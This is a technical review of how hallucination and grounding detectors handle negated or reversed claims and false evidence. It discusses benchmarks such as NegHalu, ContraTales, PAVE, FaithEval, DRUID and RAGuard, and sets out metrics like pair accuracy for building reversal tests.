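The table shows these measures for four simple detectors. The test has 100 supported claims and 100 contradicted ones, made by adding "not" to the supported claims.

| Detector | Supported claims right | Contradicted claims right | Overall accuracy | Flip rate | Pair accuracy |
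|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "hallucinated" | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Is always wrong | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Rejects any claim containing "not" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A detector that always answers "hallucinated" gets 50% accuracy because half the claims are ungrounded, but it never gets both cases in a pair right. Its flip rate is also 0%, but a detector that is always wrong has a flip rate of 100%.

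A detector that rejects any claim containing "not" can get high pair accuracy on this test, because every reversed claim in it is ungrounded. The test also needs pairs that start with a contradicted claim, so that the negated version is supported. If half the pairs were of this kind, that detector's pair accuracy would fall to 50%.

Many papers report accuracy on originals and on reversals but not on pairs. If a detector gets a share *a* of the originals right and a share *b* of the reversals, its pair accuracy is at least *a* + *b* − 1 and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. For example, 80% on originals and 70% on reversals puts pair accuracy between 50% and 70%.

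If a detector returns a score, the tester can also count how often the ungrounded version of a claim gets a higher hallucination score than the grounded version. This count needs no threshold, and it compares two versions of the same claim, whereas AUROC compares claims from different documents.

### Results on NegHalu

Seo and colleagues used four small language models as judges on NegHalu, their dataset of statements reversed with a single "not", and included two worked examples in the prompt. In the question, dialogue, summary and biography sets, half the statements were hallucinated and half were faithful before and after negation, so guessing would score 50%.

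| Judge | Questions: before → after | Dialogue: before → after | Summaries: before → after | Biographies: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.3% → 49.5% | 61.5% → 49.8% | 47.5% → 46.3% | 61.7% → 46.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.5% → 55.3% | 78.3% → 45.0% | 66.0% → 51.8% | 67.9% → 46.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.0% → 52.0% | 70.5% → 51.0% | 59.5% → 51.3% | 64.5% → 48.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.3% → 27.8% | 74.3% → 51.5% | 56.3% → 46.8% | 58.7% → 50.2% |

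Accuracy fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons, and no judge scored above 55.3% on negated statements. Seo and colleagues describe Llama 2 as robust to negation on the question, dialogue and summary sets, but its accuracy on dialogue fell by almost 12 points. On questions and summaries, it was already close to guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose.

The averages hide how the judges failed. The question, dialogue and summary sets come from HaluEval and have 1,200 statements in total. Assuming 600 of each label, Mistral's published counts work out as follows:

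| Mistral 7B on HaluEval | Before negation | After negation |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated statements judged correctly | 413 (68.8%) | 578 (96.3%) |
| Faithful statements judged correctly | 427 (71.2%) | 39 (6.5%) |
| All statements judged correctly | 840 (70.0%) | 617 (51.4%) |

Mistral's answers on the 1,200 negated statements were far from random, even though its accuracy of 51.4% was close to what guessing would give. If each wrong answer was the opposite verdict, Mistral labeled 1,139 of the statements (95%) as hallucinated. It had labeled 49% as hallucinated before negation.

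The counts before negation are not fully reliable. They imply 70.0% accuracy for Mistral, but its published accuracies on the three sets average 63.0%, and the other three models have similar mismatches. The counts after negation match the published accuracies for all four models. The finding that Mistral rejects nearly all faithful negated statements is therefore well supported, but the size of the change from before negation is less certain.

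The same counts put limits on Mistral's pair accuracy:

- When the original was faithful and its negation hallucinated, Mistral got 405 to 427 of the 600 pairs right, or about 68% to 71%.
- When the original was hallucinated and its negation faithful, it got at most 39 of the 600 pairs right, or 6.5%.

A tester who reversed only supported claims would have seen a result of about 70% and missed the bias against "not". Across all 1,200 pairs, accuracy was between 34% and 39%.

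The biography results show the same shift. Mistral labeled 25% of the sentences as hallucinated before negation and 62% after, and Llama 3's share rose from 36% to 89%. Qwen3 already labeled 89% as hallucinated before negation, which means that much of its failure has a different cause.

On the two smaller sets, from BamBoo, the F1 scores exaggerate the decline. For summaries, Mistral's F1 fell from 75.8% to 39.2%. The published recall figures imply that F1 measured success on faithful statements, which made up about 60% of this set before negation and 40% after it. The F1 of a judge that always answered "faithful" would therefore have fallen from about 75% to 57%. The change in labels explains only part of the decline, because Mistral's correct verdicts across both BamBoo sets also fell, from 202 of 288 to 119.

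Seo and colleagues also replaced a small part of the HaluEval negations with wording such as "fails to" and "impossible". Most scores still fell after negation. Llama 3's accuracy on negated questions was 45.3% in this version, ten points lower than with "not" alone. The description suggests that the replacements made up 10% of the set. If so, they could explain the whole drop only if Llama 3 judged every replaced statement correctly with "not" and wrongly with the new wording. That seems unlikely, so differences in scores between the two versions may have another cause.

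### Examples, reasoning and knowledge editing

Seo and colleagues tried three remedies. They first tested prompts with zero, two and four worked examples, with both original and negated statements among the examples. Llama 3 needed the examples just to answer in the right format, and without them it scored 2.3% on the original HaluEval statements. Even with four examples, no model scored above 51% on the negated ones.

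With four examples, asking Mistral to reason step by step raised its accuracy on original HaluEval statements from 51.7% to 70.0%, but on negated ones only from 50.6% to 51.9%. Qwen3's accuracy on negated statements rose more, from 42.0% to 53.3% with two examples. The highest accuracy on negated HaluEval statements from any combination of examples and reasoning was 53.5%.

The third remedy was knowledge editing, which changes facts stored in a model's parameters. Seo and colleagues used a method called AlphaEdit to add negated facts to Llama 3 while limiting damage to its other knowledge. Adding 1,000 general facts slightly improved the model's accuracy on negated statements but lowered it on the original biographies. The small gain is unsurprising, since a judge that has the relevant text mainly needs to compare it correctly with the statement.

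These judges had 4 to 8 billion parameters and came out between 2023 and 2025. They are much weaker than current models, so their scores are poor estimates of how a strong judge would do today. Their pattern of errors is more useful, because any judge can be biased against negated claims, and average accuracy can hide that bias.

### Newer results for judges and verifiers

Two 2026 studies compare prompted judges with MiniCheck, a dedicated verifier, but both test them on ordinary hallucinations. Their main dataset, RAGTruth, contains nearly 18,000 answers from six language models in which people marked the unsupported passages.

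Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, scored individual sentences. A 14-billion-parameter judge reached an AUROC of 0.853, MiniCheck reached 0.831 when it read the full context, and an NLI model reached 0.721.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) scored whole answers in *Grounding Probes* and got much lower figures. MiniCheck reached 0.663, and four models prompted as judges ranged from 0.418 to 0.728. The researchers gave every judge the same prompt and treat the judges' scores as lower bounds. A verifier also has to check many claims at once in a whole answer, which may explain part of the gap between the studies.

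A reversal test normally presents one claim at a time, so Bouke's setup is the closer match. But a high AUROC on ordinary sentences does not show that a judge handles reversals well, because most ordinary errors differ from the correct text in more than one word, and the judge does not have to classify both versions of the same claim correctly.

### Stories with contradictory endings

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, built a test in which the contradiction does not depend on the word "not". Their dataset, ContraTales, has 2,000 examples written by language models. Each story has three parts:

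1. The first sentence states a fact about a character, such as "Daniel can't swim."
2. Several neutral sentences describe an ordinary scene without mentioning that fact again.
3. The final sentence either respects the fact or conflicts with it.

Daniel's story ends at a swimming pool. In one version he watches the swimmers from a bench, and in the other he swims laps. Both endings fit the scene at the pool, so a detector has to connect the ending with a sentence much earlier in the story.

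The researchers trained a linear probe to classify the endings using a language model's activations and compared it with simpler detectors. The table also includes a detector that always answers "hallucinated", with scores calculated assuming the two kinds of ending are equally common.

| Detector | What it uses | F1 on the stories |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations of Gemma 2 9B after reading the story and ending | 0.75 |
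| Always "hallucinated" | Nothing | 0.67 |
| Word overlap | Words and phrases in the ending that are missing from the story | 0.66 |
| Entity check | Names in the ending that are missing from the story | 0.55 |
| Lookback Lens | How much attention a model pays to the story compared with the ending | 0.48 |

The three simpler detectors in the table did no better than a constant answer. Word overlap and the entity check can miss a contradictory ending because it can reuse the story's names and vocabulary. The probe beat the constant answer by only eight points. A probe on the larger Gemma 2 27B reached 0.84. On summaries of news articles, where the hallucinations were invented details, the 9B probe scored 0.97 to 0.99.

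Further training on 1,000 correct endings raised the 9B probe's score on the stories from 0.75 to 0.89. If the 2,000 examples are 1,000 pairs, this training used every correct ending in the dataset. Some of the gain could then come from the model having already seen the correct endings in the test.

Several of the endings that O'Neill and colleagues describe as purely logical contradictions depend on common sense. In one story, Sarah is allergic to peanuts and eats a peanut butter sandwich, which is unwise but possible. In another, Laura does not own a smartphone and sends a text, which she could do from a basic phone.

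The correct endings also create a problem for grounding tests. Nothing in Daniel's story implies that he watched from a bench, so a strict grounding detector should reject both endings. ContraTales tests whether a detector can distinguish endings that contradict the story from endings the story doesn't address. That is useful, but a two-way grounding detector could score badly and still be working correctly.

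### Probes and negated statements

Seo and colleagues also examined their judges with a *logit lens*, which estimates the model's next word from its activations at each layer. The predictions were much the same for original and negated statements, which the researchers take as a sign that the models treated "not" as an ordinary word instead of a logical operator. However, the method follows only the first word of the verdict, so the models may have represented the negation without using it.

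A probe can look for such unused information, but it can also learn the wrong feature. The standard example is SAPLMA (2023), which classifies statements as true or false from a language model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance when they negated the test sentences, according to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025). The probe may have learned a feature such as "true and contains no negation". If the training sentences are all affirmative, that feature separates the true ones from the false ones as well as truth does.

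A detector trained on negated pairs can still fail on reversed claims. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) looks for a direction in the activations that gives opposite truth values to a statement and its negation, such as "The drug lowered blood pressure" and "The drug did not lower blood pressure." But a direction that only records whether a sentence contains "not" also separates these pairs. According to Dubanowska and colleagues, later work found that CCS identified negated sentences instead of true ones.

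*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that a probe's success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. To test this, the researchers trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and applied them to negated statements about the same facts. The models ranged from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 70B. If the hypothesis is right, a probe's failure on a small model is weak evidence of how the same kind of probe would do on a larger one.

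Bürger and colleagues (2024) offered another possible explanation, that truth occupies a small subspace of the activations instead of a single direction. A two-dimensional probe could, for example, use one dimension for truth and the other for whether the statement is negated. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested a two-dimensional probe, which reached an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.952 for a linear probe that used all the dimensions. They used ordinary hallucination datasets, so the result does not show whether two dimensions are enough for negation.

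Lee and colleagues found a simple signal of hallucination, but it did not carry over well to a model's own answers. They used datasets that supply both factual and hallucinated texts, and calculated the average activation for each group. Removing the direction between the two averages reduced detection to chance. But when they applied that direction to answers that Qwen2.5 7B had written itself, the AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. This was a small trial, with one model and 817 answers. But reversal tests also supply the wrong text, so a probe trained on reversed claims could do very well on other reversed claims and fail on a model's own mistakes.

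Dubanowska and colleagues found similar failures when detectors were tested on a different dataset. Detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Even the results within RAGTruth were partly misleading, because about 86% of Llama 2 7B's answers in one task, writing text from structured data, contained hallucinations. A rule that labeled every answer in that task hallucinated and every other answer faithful scored 0.712, close to the 0.733 to 0.746 scored by ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses internal activations.

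They recommend testing each detector on a dataset it was not trained on and checking whether it respects negation and De Morgan's laws. For the drug claim, this would mean training a probe on affirmative claims and evidence, then testing it on all four combinations of original and negated claims and evidence.

### Activations that reflect recall or repetition

Probes can also detect how a model produced a statement instead of whether it is right. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers to factual questions. Some came from a strong association. For example, a model might give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because his name often appears with that city. Other wrong answers had little connection with the person in the question.

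To separate association-driven errors from unassociated ones, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They counted a wrong answer as association-driven if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. On Llama 3 8B, existing detectors reached AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93 for unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 for association-driven ones. The activations behind association-driven errors closely resembled those behind correct answers.

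This experiment tested stored knowledge rather than supplied evidence, but reversed claims could cause a similar problem. The reversed claim "The drug raised blood pressure in patients over 60" is as strongly connected to the trial sentence as the original claim is. If a probe responds to that connection, it may accept both claims.

O'Neill and colleagues ran their probe on a million passages of ordinary text and looked at those with the lowest hallucination scores. These passages consistently contained repetition, often an exact copy of an earlier sentence. A reversed claim repeats nearly all of its evidence, so a probe that gives lower scores to repetitive text could wrongly give the claim a low hallucination score.

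Unlike earlier probes, the Grounding Probe from Rathmayr and colleagues does not need access to the model that wrote the answer. A separate model reads the context, question and answer, and a linear classifier uses that model's activations from the answer. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth, far above the same models prompted as judges. Averaging results by task lowered the score with the largest model from 0.894 to 0.859, so differences between tasks explain a small part of the score. Reversed pairs would be a good further test because they would show whether the probe detects a conflict or mainly unfamiliar content.

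### Measuring dependence on the context

Another approach is to measure how much the evidence helps a language model predict a claim. Bouke's detector calculates the probability of each word (strictly, each token) with and without the evidence:

gap = average of [log *p*(word | evidence, earlier words) − log *p*(word | earlier words)]

The detector treats a claim as supported if the evidence makes it much more predictable (a large gap), and flags it if the evidence makes little difference (a small gap). The method needs no trained verifier, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

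The weakness for reversed claims is that the gap measures dependence, and a contradictory claim can depend heavily on its evidence. The trial sentence makes words such as "drug", "blood pressure" and "patients over 60" easier to predict in either version of the claim. Only the verb should become less likely after the reversal, and the average can hide this. The numbers below are invented to show the effect:

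| Claim | Change for the verb | Change for each of the other eight words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug lowered blood pressure in patients over 60 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| The drug raised blood pressure in patients over 60 | −3.0 | +1.5 | 1.0 |
| The hospital opened a new car park last spring | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would flag the car park claim and accept both drug claims. A longer reversed claim would be even harder to catch, because the changed verb would make up a smaller share of its words.

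Bouke's results show that the method can detect some contradictions. On RAGTruth, a version of the detector reached an AUROC of 0.777 for sentences that conflicted with the evidence and 0.770 for sentences that added unsupported information. But this version combined the gap with sentence length, overall predictability and several other measures of context dependence. The gap alone reached an AUROC of 0.717 to 0.745 across all errors, depending on the model.

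The experiment does not test the problem in the table, because its conflicting sentences were natural mistakes in generated answers and may differ from the evidence in many words. A direct test would give the detector an original claim, the same claim reversed by changing one word, and an equally long claim that the evidence does not address. If the reversed claim's gap was usually closer to the original's than to the unaddressed claim's, the detector would be measuring shared content more than support.

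Bouke suggests a signed version that separates reliance on a passage from contradiction, since removing a contradictory passage can make a sentence more likely. But the gap between the sentence's likelihood with and without the passage can already be negative, so the sign alone would not help when one unlikely verb is averaged with eight likely words. Looking for the largest drop in any single word's likelihood might work better, although it could falsely flag an unusual but faithful paraphrase.

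The gap can also flag a supported claim. If the model already gives a high probability to the claim that the drug lowers blood pressure, the trial sentence may add little to it. Bouke found the detector was weakest on RAGBench, a set of short-answer questions, where the gap reached only 0.603. A model could give many of those answers from memory.

### Opposite-meaning rewrites as a check without labels

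Reversals can also provide a check when nobody knows the correct answer. MetaQA, the method from Yang and colleagues, does this by having a language model judge synonymous and negated rewrites of its own answer. The scoring rule combines both kinds:

| Model's verdict on the rewrite | Synonymous version | Negated version |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Not sure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No | 1 | 0 |

The hallucination score is the average across all the rewrites, and the researchers usually flagged an answer if it scored at least 0.5. MetaQA doesn't need a reference answer, documents or access to the model's probabilities.

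Using both kinds of rewrite protects against some biases. With equal numbers of each, a model that always answers "No" or always answers "Yes" gives every answer a score of 0.5, so neither bias can make an answer look safe. A model that rejects negated sentences and accepts all others is more dangerous, because every answer scores 0 and looks safe. On NegHalu, Mistral came close to rejecting all negated statements, but it did not accept all the others.

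Yang and colleagues tested MetaQA on 1,582 questions and compared it with SelfCheckGPT, which looks for disagreement among repeated answers. With GPT-4o, MetaQA found 50% of the hallucinations on average across three datasets, and 70% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations. SelfCheckGPT found 31%, and 63% of its flags were correct. MetaQA's advantage is plausible because a model can repeat a false answer but reject it when the wording changes.

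In one example, a model answered with the common myth that people typically use about 10% of their brains. Repeated answers mostly agreed, so SelfCheckGPT gave a hallucination score of only 0.2. MetaQA gave 0.75 because the model rejected the synonymous versions of its answer and accepted most of the negated ones. However, one supposed negation, that 90% of the brain is typically unused, restated the myth. The model correctly rejected it, but the scoring rule counted the rejection as evidence that the original answer was true.

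MetaQA checks answers against the model's own knowledge. To test a grounding detector in a similar way, a tester can count the pairs in which the detector accepts both a claim and its reversal. If the reversals are valid and the evidence is consistent, 30 such pairs out of 200 mean that at least 30 of the 400 verdicts (7.5%) are wrong.

This check is only a minimum, because a detector that rejects every claim would pass it. Catching that failure requires some claims that the tester knows are supported.

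## True claims paired with false evidence

Reversing the evidence can produce a text that contradicts a true claim. For example, amlodipine lowers blood pressure in patients over 60, but a tester could pair the claim "Amlodipine lowered blood pressure in patients over 60" with the invented evidence "In the 2024 trial, amlodipine did not lower blood pressure in patients over 60". A grounding detector should label the claim "contradicted", even though a fact-checker deciding whether it is true has good reason to doubt the text and accept the claim.

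### Two tasks with different correct answers

The two tasks agree when the evidence is accurate and disagree when it is false:

| The claim is... | The evidence... | Grounding verdict | Fact-checking verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | supports it | supported | true |
| true | contradicts it | contradicted | true |
| false | supports it | supported | false |
| false | contradicts it | contradicted | false |

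A fact-checker can't know in advance which row applies, so it shouldn't always resist a surprising text. Suppose a model's stored answer to a yes-or-no question is right with probability *p*, the text is right with probability *t*, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, exactly one is right, and the chance that it is the stored answer is:

*p*(1 − *t*) / [*p*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *p*)*t*]

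With *p* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.8, the stored answer is right about 69% of the time. If the text comes from a more reliable source, with *t* = 0.95, this falls to about 32%. A grounding detector does not weigh the reliability of the stored answer against that of the text.

The instruction therefore has to specify the model's task. "Treat the text as true and use nothing else" is clear, but "Is this claim correct, given the text?" could mean either task.

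### PAVE's results

*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* scores models as fact-checkers. Its PAVE test pairs fact-checked claims with false evidence written by GPT-4o. The researchers first asked each model about a claim several times without evidence, and called the verdict stable if every run gave the same answer. They then supplied false evidence where the verdict had been right and real evidence where it had been wrong.

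| Model | Claims with a correct, stable verdict | Kept that verdict against false evidence | Corrected a wrong, stable verdict after real evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 60.8% | 71.7% | 40.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.5% | 71.6% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.6% | 50.6% | 29.8% |
| Phi-4 | 22.6% | 49.4% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 40.2% | 24.7% |
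| Llama3-8B | 46.4% | 30.0% | 30.8% |

The prompt told the models to rely on "the provided information and your internal knowledge", and to answer only "support" or "refute". Keeping a correct verdict therefore counted as a success, though it would usually be a failure for a grounding detector. Subtracting the figures from 100% adapts them to that use and reverses the models' ranking: DeepSeek-v3 followed the false evidence in 28.3% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 59.8% and Llama3-8B in about 70%.

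These scores do not properly measure grounding. The models were told to use what they knew, and might have done better if told to ignore it. They also could not answer "not addressed". If the false evidence did not address the claim, as with the passage about rising premiums and the claim about bankruptcy, a model had to answer from memory, and its answer counted as resistance. In the audit of 100 cases, 12% of the false evidence did not support the intended verdict. If that rate holds here, even a model that read the evidence perfectly could appear to resist it in up to 12% of cases.

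The comparison between models is also uneven, because each model was tested only on the claims it had already judged correctly, which for Mistral 7B was about one in 18. Most of these were false claims that the models had correctly rejected, with a share of 86% for Mistral and at least 59% for the others. The published rates therefore mostly measure how well models resist false evidence supporting false claims, and only partly measure the situation in the amlodipine example.

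Real evidence is a fairer test of whether the models used the text, because both tasks then have the same correct answer. Llama3-8B followed false evidence in about 70% of cases but accepted real evidence in only 31%. A model that always followed its context would not show such a gap. One possible reason for the gap is that GPT-4o wrote the false evidence to settle the claim, while the collected evidence sometimes didn't address it.

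The paper's summary measure, the *margin*, is even harder to reinterpret as a measure of grounding. It is the rate of keeping correct verdicts plus the rate of correcting wrong ones, minus 1. A perfect fact-checker would score 1 (1 + 1 − 1). A perfect grounding detector would score 0 (0 + 1 − 1) because it always follows the text, and a model that ignored all evidence would also score 0 (1 + 0 − 1).

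### FaithEval's counterfactual science questions

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite behaviour in *FaithEval*, which rewards models for following false text. They took about 1,000 multiple-choice school science questions from ARC-Challenge and had a language model write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer to each. One question is why a tree branch floats on water. The correct answer is that wood is buoyant, but the invented passage describes wood as magnetic, and models are expected to answer that it is magnetic.

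The prompt told models to answer "using only the information provided in the context", so these results measure something closer to grounding than PAVE's do. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly without any passage. With the false passages, it gave the expected answer 47.5% of the time. People scored 95% on a sample, which suggests the passages usually made the expected answer clear.

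The automatic check on the passages was weak because it only required every word of the expected answer to appear. A passage could pass by mentioning magnetic wood without giving magnetism as the reason wood floats. The question is also still about real branches, which may encourage a model to answer from memory despite the instruction.

Another part of FaithEval suggests that models don't have trouble reading a text just because it is invented. Ming and colleagues rewrote passages from ten reading-comprehension datasets to support a different answer. Given only the rewritten passage, most models did no worse than with the original. Command R, for example, scored 88% on the rewritten passages and 81% on the originals. These questions ask mainly about details in a document, and models are less likely to have firm prior answers to them than to questions about why wood floats. The two parts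 of FaithEval also use different formats, so the comparison is only suggestive. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow the instruction more reliably.

### Replacing entities instead of reversing meaning

Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, made 99,094 conflicts by a simpler method. They started with questions and passages from SQuAD and TriviaQA, then processed each one automatically:

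1. Find the person, place, date or other named entity in the passage that answers the question.
2. Choose a different entity of the same type from a bank of 76,953.
3. Replace every occurrence of the original in the passage.
4. Make the new entity the expected answer.

In an altered passage about Lourdes, for instance, the Virgin Mary appears to Kiyomori instead of to Saint Bernadette Soubirous. A model that answers "Kiyomori" has used the passage, and one that answers "Saint Bernadette" has probably used its memory. The dataset is mainly for training, and the paper reports no model results.

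The replacements can leave the passage inconsistent. One modified passage gives a man's birthplace as "Amritsar, Illinois", and pronouns or abbreviations may still refer to the original entity. The researchers checked 200 passages and all passed, but they checked only whether the name and length had changed as intended. The sample came entirely from SQuAD. In an example from TriviaQA, the expected answer changes from the Maldives to Sri Lanka, but the modified passage still gives the Maldives as the country that uses the rufiyaa, so unless this is a misprint, the passage supports the old answer.

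Replacing an entity and reversing a finding test different skills. The table uses the amlodipine claim with two altered versions of its evidence:

| Altered evidence | Correct verdict | What a detector has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| In the 2024 trial, metformin lowered blood pressure in patients over 60 | not addressed | the drug is different |
| In the 2024 trial, amlodipine did not lower blood pressure in patients over 60 | contradicted | the finding is reversed |

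A detector that only checks whether the claim's names appear in the evidence would reject evidence in which a name has been replaced, but accept evidence that keeps the names and negates the claim or reverses the effect. Entity replacement is therefore a poor test of whether a detector handles negation or the direction of an effect. It works better for questions with one possible answer, where the name the model chooses shows which source it used. Turning such questions into claims works only if the relation allows a single value.

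This difference may explain one of PAVE's results. Most models resisted false evidence less when GPT-4o had changed the overall meaning than when it had swapped entities, and the researchers conclude that changes of meaning are harder to resist. But after some swaps, such as Yemen to Oman, the evidence no longer addresses the claim. A model that must choose between "support" and "refute" would then reasonably rely on memory.

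### Conflicting evidence found on the web

Generated conflicts may not resemble those in the evidence a search system returns. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues built DRUID to compare the two in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024). They took 1,329 claims from fact-checking sources and from a dataset about disputed borders. For each claim they collected up to five pieces of evidence, mostly from Google and Bing results. Two crowd workers judged whether each piece was relevant and what it implied about the claim.

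DRUID was compared with two sets of generated conflicts. CounterFact uses short template sentences, such as "Geoffrey Hinton is employed by BBC". ConflictQA pairs a model's own answers with longer passages that agree or disagree with them.

| | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of evidence, in characters | 45 | 570 | 745 |
| Average Jaccard similarity of claim and evidence | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
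| Evidence with hedging words | 0.06% | 15.3% | 36.5% |
| Evidence that does not settle the claim | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The last row matters most for grounding tests. Suppose a three-way detector correctly classifies 95% of supported and contradicted claims but only 60% of unaddressed ones. It would score 95% on a test with only original and reversed evidence, but about 77% with DRUID's mixture of relevant evidence.

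Hagström and colleagues also measured how often the evidence disagreed with the answer Llama 3.1 8B had given without it. This happened with 97.4% of the supporting evidence in CounterFact, 71.2% of the refuting evidence in ConflictQA and 58.1% of the supporting evidence in DRUID. They describe such conflicts as rare in retrieved text, although they occurred with more than half of DRUID's supporting evidence. A conflict doesn't mean that the evidence is false, since the model's first answer may be wrong.

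Their claim that generated datasets exaggerate how much models use evidence depends on the prompt. They measured use by how far the evidence moved a model's probabilities towards the appropriate verdict. Without worked examples, Llama scored 0.34 on DRUID and 0.56 to 0.57 on the generated sets. With three examples, it scored 0.84 on DRUID and 0.71 to 0.74 on the generated sets. The researchers had selected the three-example prompt using DRUID cases, which may have favoured that dataset. The questions also differed, with the first prompt asking whether the claim was true based on the evidence and the second asking whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim.

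### Misleading Reddit posts

DRUID's evidence varies in quality, but the researchers did not select it for being wrong. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, looked specifically for misleading text. Their dataset, RAGuard, has 2,648 PolitiFact-rated claims by US presidential candidates and 16,331 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged whether each post agreed with the claim. If its answer conflicted with PolitiFact's rating, the researchers labelled the post "misleading". They labelled 11.1% of posts this way, while 72.5% were unrelated.

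The next table gives the accuracy of four models at judging whether the claims were true:

| Model | No posts | Five retrieved posts | A misleading post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

The prompt warned that the context was "NOT ALWAYS relevant or correct" and told the models to use their own judgement. These verdicts are therefore clear failures of fact-checking, but many could be correct as judgements of grounding.

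The study's design partly explains the size of the drop. The researchers defined misleading posts as those that had led GPT-4 to the wrong answer, and other models often make the same mistakes. Only 788 claims had such a post, so the models' accuracy on those claims when shown no posts would be a better baseline than their accuracy on the whole set. The results with five retrieved posts are more relevant to ordinary use. The retrieved posts included a misleading one for 44.8% of claims, yet three of the four models lost less than six points.

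Many of the misleading posts in RAGuard don't strictly contradict the claim. One post asks "Is it normal to be taxed this much?", and a model treats it as evidence of a tax increase. Another post describes employment in a different year from the claim. The correct grounding verdict in both cases is "not addressed". RAGuard's labels describe a post's effect on GPT-4, so someone would have to relabel the posts before using them to test a grounding detector.

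### What generated conflicts gain and lose

The main advantage of a generated reversal is that the tester can keep the study, patients and outcome fixed and change only the finding, so a wrong verdict has few possible causes. With a Reddit post, a wrong verdict could come from the tone, a different date, an irrelevant number or a real contradiction.

Generating cases also takes much less work than labelling real evidence by hand. Ju and colleagues produced nearly 100,000 cases in about five and a half hours on one computer, without a graphics processor. Each of DRUID's 5,490 cases needed two human judgements. The label of a carefully reversed sentence is also more certain, because people don't always agree about real evidence. DRUID's annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

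The disadvantage is that this certainty comes from removing much of what makes real evidence difficult. Retrieved passages contain hedged statements, omit dates and often don't settle the claim. They also rarely contradict a well-known fact outright. A search about amlodipine, for example, is more likely to return a trial of a different dose than a report that the drug doesn't work. High accuracy on reversed evidence is therefore a poor estimate of accuracy in use, though a detector that often fails on clear, well-checked reversals is still a reason for serious concern.

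### Separating reading from remembering

A detector that accepts the amlodipine claim despite the reversed evidence may have missed the word "not" or relied on what it learned about the drug in training. A tester can distinguish these explanations in three ways.

The first is to run the claim without evidence. The question has to change, because the correct grounding verdict on an empty context is always "not addressed". PAVE prompted the model for a verdict based only on its internal knowledge. One run isn't enough to establish what a model knows. For Llama3-8B, the share of claims with inconsistent verdicts levelled off only after about 20 runs. Even a stable answer may not reflect knowledge, since a model that rejects every unfamiliar claim will be consistent and will be right about all the false ones.

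Tests can also use events from after the model's training cutoff. PAVE includes 3,995 claims about events in 2024 and 2025, all true and paired with real evidence. The researchers kept only claims that the model had rejected without evidence. When given the evidence, Llama3-8B accepted 97.3% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 26.4%. But a model that accepts everything would score 100%, so a grounding test would also need reversed evidence for the same events.

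A model can also judge a claim correctly when the event happened after its knowledge cutoff. GPT-4o-mini's self-reported cutoff was October 2023, but it still judged that Everton would play their last match at Goodison Park in May 2025, partly from information about the club's planned move. Such tests also stop working as newer models are trained on data about the events.

The third option is to invent the entities. A model has no facts to recall about a made-up drug, and the test never goes out of date. The model's general expectations can still interfere. It may assume that a drug in a trial usually works, or guess the drug's purpose from its name, since many real blood pressure drugs end in "-pril" or "-olol".

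In the running example, the claim is always that a drug lowered blood pressure in patients over 60. A tester could use both an invented drug, Quellidor, and a real one, midodrine, which raises blood pressure.

| Evidence | Correct verdict | Amlodipine | Quellidor | Midodrine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug lowered blood pressure | supported | fits stored knowledge | nothing specific to remember | conflicts with stored knowledge |
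| The drug did not lower blood pressure | contradicted | conflicts with stored knowledge | nothing specific to remember | fits stored knowledge |

The correct verdict depends only on the row. If a detector fails on the reversed evidence for all three drugs, it probably has trouble reading negation. If it handles Quellidor correctly but accepts the amlodipine claim in both rows and rejects the midodrine claim in both, it is probably relying on memory. A real test would need many drugs of each kind, because one name could have unexpected associations.

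The tester can then repeat the test with a fact-checking instruction. A model that distinguishes the two tasks should accept the amlodipine claim more often, despite the reversed evidence. Its verdicts on Quellidor should change little, because the text is still the only specific information it has about the drug.
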